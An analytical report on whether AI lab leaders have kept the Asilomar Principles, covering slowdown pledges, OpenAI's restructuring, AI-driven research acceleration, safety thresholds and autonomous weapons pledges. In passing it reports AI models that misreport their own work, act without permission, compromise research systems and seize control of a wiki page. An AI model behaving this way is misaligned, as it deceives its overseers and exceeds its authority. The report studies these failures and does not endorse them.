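On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but that it was not always honest about what it had done. It also sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

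This cancellation is the best evidence that a signatory's former company would give up a commercial advantage for safety. OpenAI cancelled the launch even though it had a finished product, a launch date and strong rivals. The sacrifice was limited, however. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also acted without involving its rivals, so the decision satisfies the part of principle 5 about cutting corners but not the part about cooperating.

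### What the leaders signed from 2023 to 2025

Musk was the only one of the seven to back FLI's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Altman said the following month that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

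Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and announced the company publicly in July. Critics understandably thought he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. But he did not break the letter's terms, because xAI's first model was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own account and came out that November, after the six months had ended. The objection applies to his later conduct, since he went on to build much larger systems without the safety protocols that the letter had said developers should agree on during the pause.

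In May 2023 Sutskever and Legg joined Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in signing the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It was a more serious admission than anything in the 2015 letter, because these five were now selling the technology or about to. But signing required very little of them, since a company head could sign and go on building larger models in the belief that careful developers were part of the solution.

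FLI's October 2025 statement, which neither Altman nor Suleyman signed, was much harder for company leaders to accept. Principle 23 allows people to develop superintelligence if they do so for everyone's benefit, and lets developers decide whether their ideals are "widely shared". The 2025 statement would prohibit development until the public supported it. A prohibition would also have been awkward for Sutskever, whose company is called Safe Superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 early signatories, including five Nobel laureates and religious and political figures from both left and right.

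### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all said they would support a pause under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute described those conditions as heavy in its index. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and none explained what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

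A conditional promise to pause can still be useful. If every company is willing to stop when the others do, they only need someone to arrange it. But without an agreed trigger or a way to check, no company can tell whether the conditions have been met, so each can keep its promise without ever pausing.

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for laws that would let the government block dangerous AI systems and require tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but it applies to almost any safety law that a leading company supports.

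On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate change of pace.

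According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Some of them had the authority to slow their own company's work, but they asked the government instead because, as Hassabis had said at Asilomar in 2017, whoever slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman, too, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

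The companies soon took different approaches. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted on 14 August that its safety measures were good enough to continue, and OpenAI announced a pause in some model work four days later. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In an early September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing their work.

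On 12 September, a month after Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for independent auditors, international cooperation and slower improvement in AI capabilities. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, timed the exchange at nine hours. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, noted that an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety a few days before the essay appeared.

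Four people who had discussed the race at Asilomar now agreed publicly that it was too fast, but their replies did not amount to a plan. Musk's full reply, quoted in the title of Brewster (2026), was "Dario is right." He did not mention his own company's models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra nine days earlier.

The US government was not ready to organise a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). President Trump also rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

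### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

Amodei had anticipated the difficulty. He wrote that the government did not need to take part in safety talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver" to permit them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

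The plaintiffs object to what their complaint calls "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cited the employees' July statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. This is weak evidence, because the employees were asking the government to act, which the plaintiffs say is acceptable.

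To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement. American courts do not usually infer one just because competitors have said or done similar things, and the four men made their statements in public. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, though, because a company's lawyers may advise it to avoid safety talks with rivals until a court has ruled.

The suit exposes a gap in principle 5, under which teams should cooperate on safety standards. Such cooperation sounds much more acceptable to a competition regulator than an agreement to release products later, but in practice the two overlap. If four companies agree that every new model needs three months of outside testing, they have set a safety standard and also delayed their products by up to three months.

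A government can avoid this problem by imposing the same tests on everyone. By early December the White House was moving in that direction, despite Trump's earlier response. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before any advanced model is released. If these measures take effect, companies will have much less need to trust one another.

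### OpenAI's structure and the good of all humanity

Principle 23 restricts what superintelligence is used for but not who owns it. Ownership still affects who profits and who can later change that purpose. OpenAI is the most useful test case because its original legal structure was meant to protect its mission from its investors.

| | From 2015 | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
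| Who does the work | A non-profit | A for-profit subsidiary | OpenAI Group, a public-benefit corporation |
| Who has ultimate control | The non-profit's board | The non-profit's board | The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | None | Capped | Ordinary shares, with no cap |

A public-benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. When the change took effect, the Foundation owned about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

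The cap had been the part of the old design closest to principle 23. OpenAI limited its first outside investors to 100 times their money and promised everything above that to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment grew to $10 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would receive $9 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps all $10 billion. The Foundation still benefits from its own shares and can receive more if the company's value rises enormously. But it no longer has first claim on the extreme profits that superintelligence might bring.

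In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed a bigger change that would have ended the non-profit's control, but it dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead on conditions, one of which was that directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

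That condition is stronger than anything in the Asilomar Principles, because public officials can enforce it. But legal control can fail in practice. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its undisputed power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the employees, many of whom had valuable stakes in the company, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. When the new structure began, the boards of the Foundation and the company had almost the same members, which made it harder for one to check the other.

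OpenAI's competitors are no closer to the ideal. Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can choose a majority of the company's directors. Google DeepMind belongs entirely to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in 2021 it gave up a long attempt to gain more independence. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped its public-benefit status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

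### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had used money meant for a charity to build a business, and he also sued Microsoft for helping them. But emails in the case showed that in 2017 Musk had wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI himself.

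The outcome of the three-week trial in Oakland, California, depended on when the alleged wrong had happened. Under the limitation period for the first claim, Musk could not sue over harm that took place before 5 August 2021. OpenAI said he was too late, because he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and, by his account, OpenAI removed its profit caps. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to settle the question before the verdict because it depended on disputed facts.

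On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jury found for Microsoft on the same ground. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge expected Musk to have difficulty on appeal. According to The American Bazaar, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and warned that the result would encourage people to "loot charities".

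OpenAI's victory does not show that its restructuring was consistent with its founding purpose, because no court decided that question. The attorneys general came closer to addressing it when they negotiated the 2025 terms, but their job was to protect charitable assets under state law. Neither they nor the jury had any reason to consider principle 23.

### The case for staying in front

OpenAI's main defence is that a pure non-profit could not have paid for the work. When it created the for-profit arm in 2019, it said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing. The figures in Musk's own lawsuit support this, since Microsoft's 2023 investment was more than 250 times his total contributions. Some funding also depended on OpenAI's structure, since SoftBank could have cut its 2025 investment by as much as $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

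This explains why OpenAI needed investors, but not why humanity needed OpenAI to be among the leaders. Anthropic has offered an answer, which is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others, and that some dangers can be studied only in the most capable models. Bostrom had suggested at Asilomar that a responsible leader could use its advantage to slow down at the critical moment. Amodei also used to argue that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

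Nearly every founder has used some version of this argument about the others. Musk helped to create OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google, Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk then founded xAI because he distrusted OpenAI. In January 2017 the seven future leaders worked at two AI laboratories, so a single agreement could have covered them all. They now work for six rival companies, and the Chinese developers would also have to join any agreement.

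We cannot know whether the race would have been slower without them. Meta and the Chinese companies would probably have built large models anyway, perhaps with less safety research to draw on. But we can check whether the leaders have used their position as the argument requires. OpenAI's two-week pause and its cancelled model are examples of a leader giving up some of its advantage for safety. The weakened pause pledges are counterexamples, because a company that will stop only when its competitors do is not using its lead.

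By September 2026 even Amodei no longer thought careful development at the frontier was enough. He wrote that he had become convinced in the previous few months that dealing with the risks required "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement".

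## The principle on self-improving AI

The pace of AI development, which Amodei wanted to slow, increasingly depends on AI itself. Frontier companies use their models to write code, run experiments and monitor training. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth.

Hassabis, who still runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who runs xAI, both signed that text, so critics can hold them to it. But the most detailed public data on AI-driven research come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives attended the conference but are not confirmed signatories.

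### When the principle applies

Under principle 22, a company may build self-improving AI, use it to develop the next model and sell the result, as long as it takes strict safety and control measures. It is hard to tell when a company has built self-improving AI, because people still direct the research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet". The people who approved principle 22 did not choose between this definition and a looser one, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. The principle does not yet apply to Anthropic's models under the strict definition, but it probably does under the looser one. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

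The word "designed" gives companies less of a loophole than it did in 2017. OpenAI openly aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) commented on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares. He concluded that "closing the loop" of self-improvement was Anthropic's core business plan. A company that announces such a goal can hardly claim that it did not design its systems to pursue it.

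"Rapidly" is also open to interpretation. If AI doubles the speed of progress, two years of improvement take one year. That is very fast for a government trying to pass a law, but slow compared with the few-day takeoff Musk imagined at Asilomar.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of creating an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's AI agents, programs that do tasks largely on their own, ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

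Success rates measure useful work better than running time does. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training, but failed at 75 per cent of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

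These figures probably make the agents look somewhat more capable than they are, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have little reason to choose ones they expect an agent to fail. For its September figures, OpenAI also used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

OpenAI's researchers still decided what to work on and which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But human direction becomes a weaker safeguard as automated work grows, because people cannot check all of it. Anthropic similarly warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its AI does more of the research.

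### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

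METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main evidence it could publish was an index that combines models' scores on many tests.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
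| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration caused by AI | Perhaps 80% |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making about 23 months of progress in a year. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would mean the acceleration is overstated, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The 80 per cent is a guess that METR called substantially uncertain.

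Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That danger is real, and avoiding it fits the spirit of principle 5, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

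Released models are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise steady progress. Including the models Anthropic had kept internal made the acceleration much clearer.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

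Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If algorithms normally account for a share *s* of progress, they must improve (1 + *s*)/*s* times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is a half, and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds.

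Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, which gives a simple formula:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of discovery therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allowed for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and estimated a speed-up of perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

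The result depends heavily on the square root. If labour matters more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold increase in the rate of discovery takes less than four times the labour. With an exponent of 0.3, the same increase takes about 21 times the labour. The staff reports are also weak support for the figure of ten, since people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Cotra wrote that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Selman's 2015 objection still applies, because the remaining problems may get harder faster than the researchers improve. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Principle 22 applies either way, because it covers systems that "could" lead to rapid growth, and after METR's assessment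 it would be hard to argue that Anthropic's systems could not.

### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written their own version of "rapidly" and "strict" into a safety policy. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026.

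| Company | Threshold | What it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Stronger security | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI fully automates AI research, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
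| Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates AI progress or, at a higher level, can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase | Work towards published goals for security, monitoring and alignment | Senior executives, the board and the company's trust |

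The 2025 versions may include promises that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would no longer make, since FLI found in its 2026 index that both had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause.

A sustained doubling largely due to AI would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold increase at which OpenAI committed to halting. OpenAI's "High" level seems much closer to what its research intern can do, although the company did not connect the two in its September announcement.

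Anthropic also had to explain what it meant by doubling. Readers noticed that the policy could refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it meant progress. By Cotra's figures, researchers' productivity would have doubled long before AI progress did, so the other reading would have triggered the threshold much earlier.

### How Anthropic reached its threshold

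METR had twice criticised Anthropic's judgements about this risk. In May METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample. In August Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

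*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's share-sale documents, which changed quickly that autumn. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

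A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's rate of progress over a series of models. Basing the decision on a forecast is useful because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic has not published the forecast, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the decision came early or late.

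Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Zinner describes these as recording important development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and testing systematically whether models are aligned. Another goal was to get better at finding ways around the safeguards on its models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is useful, but the tests concerned filters against biological weapons, which have little to do with controlling AI that improves itself.

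### Do these policies fulfil principle 22?

The companies can reasonably argue that they comply with Principle 22. It permits self-improving AI, and all three have set thresholds with measures attached, which is more specific than anything agreed at Asilomar. Anthropic let METR examine data that no other company had shown it, then declared the threshold met just before selling shares, when the news might have worried investors. OpenAI interrupted training after its agents compromised its research systems, and promised to slow or stop again if it found a risk unacceptable.

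The case against the companies is that their measures are not "strict". Each company writes its own policy, judges whether it has reached the threshold and can revise the text. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's trust provides some independent oversight, but Mowshowitz reads the share-sale documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

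Disclosure also depends on the companies. In September, Fortune reported evidence that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed an incident in which a group of its agents seized control of a page on a German wiki.

OpenAI's data show that a strict control on one model can leave research almost unaffected. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model because of what the model might be able to do in cyberattacks. Over the next week, in the training that OpenAI analysed, researchers gave Astra-class models 59.2 per cent less computing power and other models 17.2 per cent more. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI published these figures and concluded that computing power moves to other uses when a company restricts one of them.

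This exposes a weakness in the principle as well as in the policies. Principle 22 covers "AI systems", as if a single machine would improve itself. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the improvement comes from researchers and several models working together, using a great deal of computing power. A company could control each model carefully while the whole process kept accelerating. Anthropic's threshold addresses this better than the principle does, because it measures the pace of progress across models.

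The policies fulfil principle 22 on a lenient reading, since the companies apply safety and control measures. They do not fulfil it if "strict" means that someone outside the company can stop the work, or that the measures must be good enough for the system the company intends to build. OpenAI has admitted that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement, yet it has set a date for an automated researcher. Setting a date is compatible with the principle only if the company is prepared to miss it.

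### Proposals for a ban

Some members of Congress want to make that decision by law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Neither proposal has become law. Both go further than principle 22, which lets a developer continue if its safeguards are strict enough.

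Legislators would have to settle the definition of self-improving AI, which the participants at Asilomar left open. If they banned only AI that builds its successor without human help, companies could keep using AI to speed up development until just before that point. If they banned any AI that helps build better AI, they would outlaw the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use every day. A limit on the pace of progress, like Anthropic's threshold, would avoid both problems, but a regulator could not enforce it without the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

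OpenAI has proposed that the law require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress could subpoena Anthropic, which would be quicker.

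## The weapons principle and the 2018 pledge

Principle 18 is the only Asilomar Principle that deals with lethal autonomous weapons, and it warns against an arms race in them. FLI also published two longer texts on the subject, an open letter in July 2015 and a pledge in July 2018. Signatories of the pledge made a promise about their own conduct, and that promise is easier to check than anything in the principles.

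### From a ban to a promise

AI researchers announced the 2015 letter on 28 July at their field's main international conference. The letter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". One example is an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people make all the targeting decisions for those.

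The signatories mainly argued that autonomous weapons would be cheap to make because, unlike nuclear weapons, they don't need rare and expensive materials. If one major power developed them, others would follow, and mass production would turn them into "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", which warlords and terrorists could afford. The signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines could save lives on the owner's side, but said it could also make going to war easier. They wanted "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as precedents.

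A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. The ban could still deter governments and companies that care about their reputations.

Principle 18 is much weaker than the letter, since a country could build thousands of autonomous weapons without violating it if no rival responded. Principle 16, on human control, does not rule out these weapons either. Under it, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", so a general could choose to delegate the decision to kill. The guests at Asilomar included both the head of the American intelligence services' research agency and a campaigner against these weapons, so a stronger text might not have reached 90 per cent support.

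Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* agreed that people should never leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. They called for national and international laws against lethal autonomous weapons and, because such laws did not exist, promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. In Conn (2018), *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Max Tegmark welcomed this as a shift "from talk to action".

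The letter proposes a ban on "offensive" weapons, while the pledge is about "lethal" ones, so they cover slightly different weapons. A drone that finds and destroys an unstaffed radar station by itself is offensive but is not designed to kill anyone, so the pledge probably does not apply. An automatic gun that guards a border and shoots intruders is arguably defensive, so the letter's ban might not cover it, but the pledge does. Conn explained that FLI's definition leaves out systems that only defend against other weapons.

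The word "support" is the hardest part of the pledge to interpret. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose AI model to a defence ministry, whose engineers use it to write software for an autonomous weapon. The pledge does not specify whether this counts as support, or whether the answer depends on what the company knew. Lucid, an AI company that signed the pledge, went further in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. It promised not to allow the use of its AI technology "for weaponry", a promise that covers its customers' conduct and every kind of weapon.

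### Who signed

Hassabis and Musk are the only two of the seven future leaders confirmed to have signed all three texts. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, named both among the notable signatories of the 2015 letter. Stop Killer Robots (2017) lists Hassabis and Suleyman among the company founders who wrote to the United Nations that year.

| Person | 2015 weapons letter | Asilomar Principles | 2018 pledge |
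|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Shane Legg | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Ilya Sutskever | Unconfirmed | On widely circulated lists | Unconfirmed |
| Sam Altman | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Dario Amodei | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

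"Unconfirmed" does not mean that someone refused to sign. The 2015 letter now has 34,378 signatures, and about 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the day FLI announced it.

DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation and comes first on FLI's list, under the name Google DeepMind. Google itself, OpenAI, Tesla and SpaceX are not on the list of organisations. Anthropic and xAI did not exist yet. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, signed as an individual.

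A personal pledge still matters when the person who signed it runs a company. Musk did not commit SpaceX or Tesla, but if he approved a contract to build a lethal autonomous weapon, he would be participating in its development, which he pledged not to do. The same reasoning applies to Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Suleyman at Microsoft AI.

### Three kinds of military AI

The 2015 letter said that AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, "without creating new tools for killing people". Even so, critics often treat any work for an army as a breach of these texts.

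| Use | Example | Who decides to attack | Do the letter and pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General military use | Translating documents, planning supplies, finding software flaws | AI has no direct part in an attack | No |
| Decision support for targeting | Software that suggests targets to an officer | The officer | No, if the officer really decides |
| Lethal autonomous weapon | A drone that finds and kills people by itself | The machine | Yes |

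It can be hard to distinguish decision support from an autonomous weapon. Suppose software suggests 100 targets in an hour and one officer has to approve or reject each. That leaves 36 seconds per target, too little time to check much of the evidence. A person still authorises every attack, so the system falls outside FLI's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. But the officer's control is hardly "meaningful", the word used in the 2015 letter. Following the purpose of the texts as well as their wording would require knowing how much time and information the officer had.

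### Google drops its weapons exclusion

In 2018 Google also published its own rules. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), it did so in response to protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew its Maven contract, and it promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted by DatacenterDynamics.

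This went well beyond the pledge by covering weapons under full human control. The phrase "directly facilitate" could also include software that selects targets for an officer.

Google removed the exclusion on 4 February 2025. Hassabis defended the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google executive who had spoken about the economy at the 2015 conference in San Juan. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should create AI that "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025). The new rules require "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

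Their argument is a good reason for Google to work with democratic governments, but it does not explain why that work should include weapons. Google could have kept its exclusion of weapons and supported national security through cyber defence or logistics.

Hassabis did not break the 2018 pledge by defending the new policy, because Google can build many weapons that are not autonomous. DeepMind also remains on FLI's list. But the old rule had kept Google well away from anything the pledge forbids, and more now depends on DeepMind keeping its own promise. If Google used DeepMind's models to build a lethal autonomous weapon, DeepMind would have broken the pledge even though Google never signed it.

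### OpenAI, xAI and the Pentagon contracts

OpenAI's usage policy once prohibited all "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company removed that phrase but still barred customers from using its services to develop or use weapons. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. The change allowed general military use but left a weapons ban that was still broader than the pledge.

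In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept later sued for records of the companies' military work, and Biddle (2026) described an "intimate relationship" between the companies and the armed forces in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The contracts are good evidence that all four companies had accepted military use, but they are not evidence that any of them was building autonomous weapons.

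The terms became more important in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked to use AI models for "all lawful purposes". Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's demands. Altman said OpenAI's agreement still reflected the principle of human responsibility for the use of force.

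"All lawful purposes" could include lethal autonomous weapons, since no American law bans them. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

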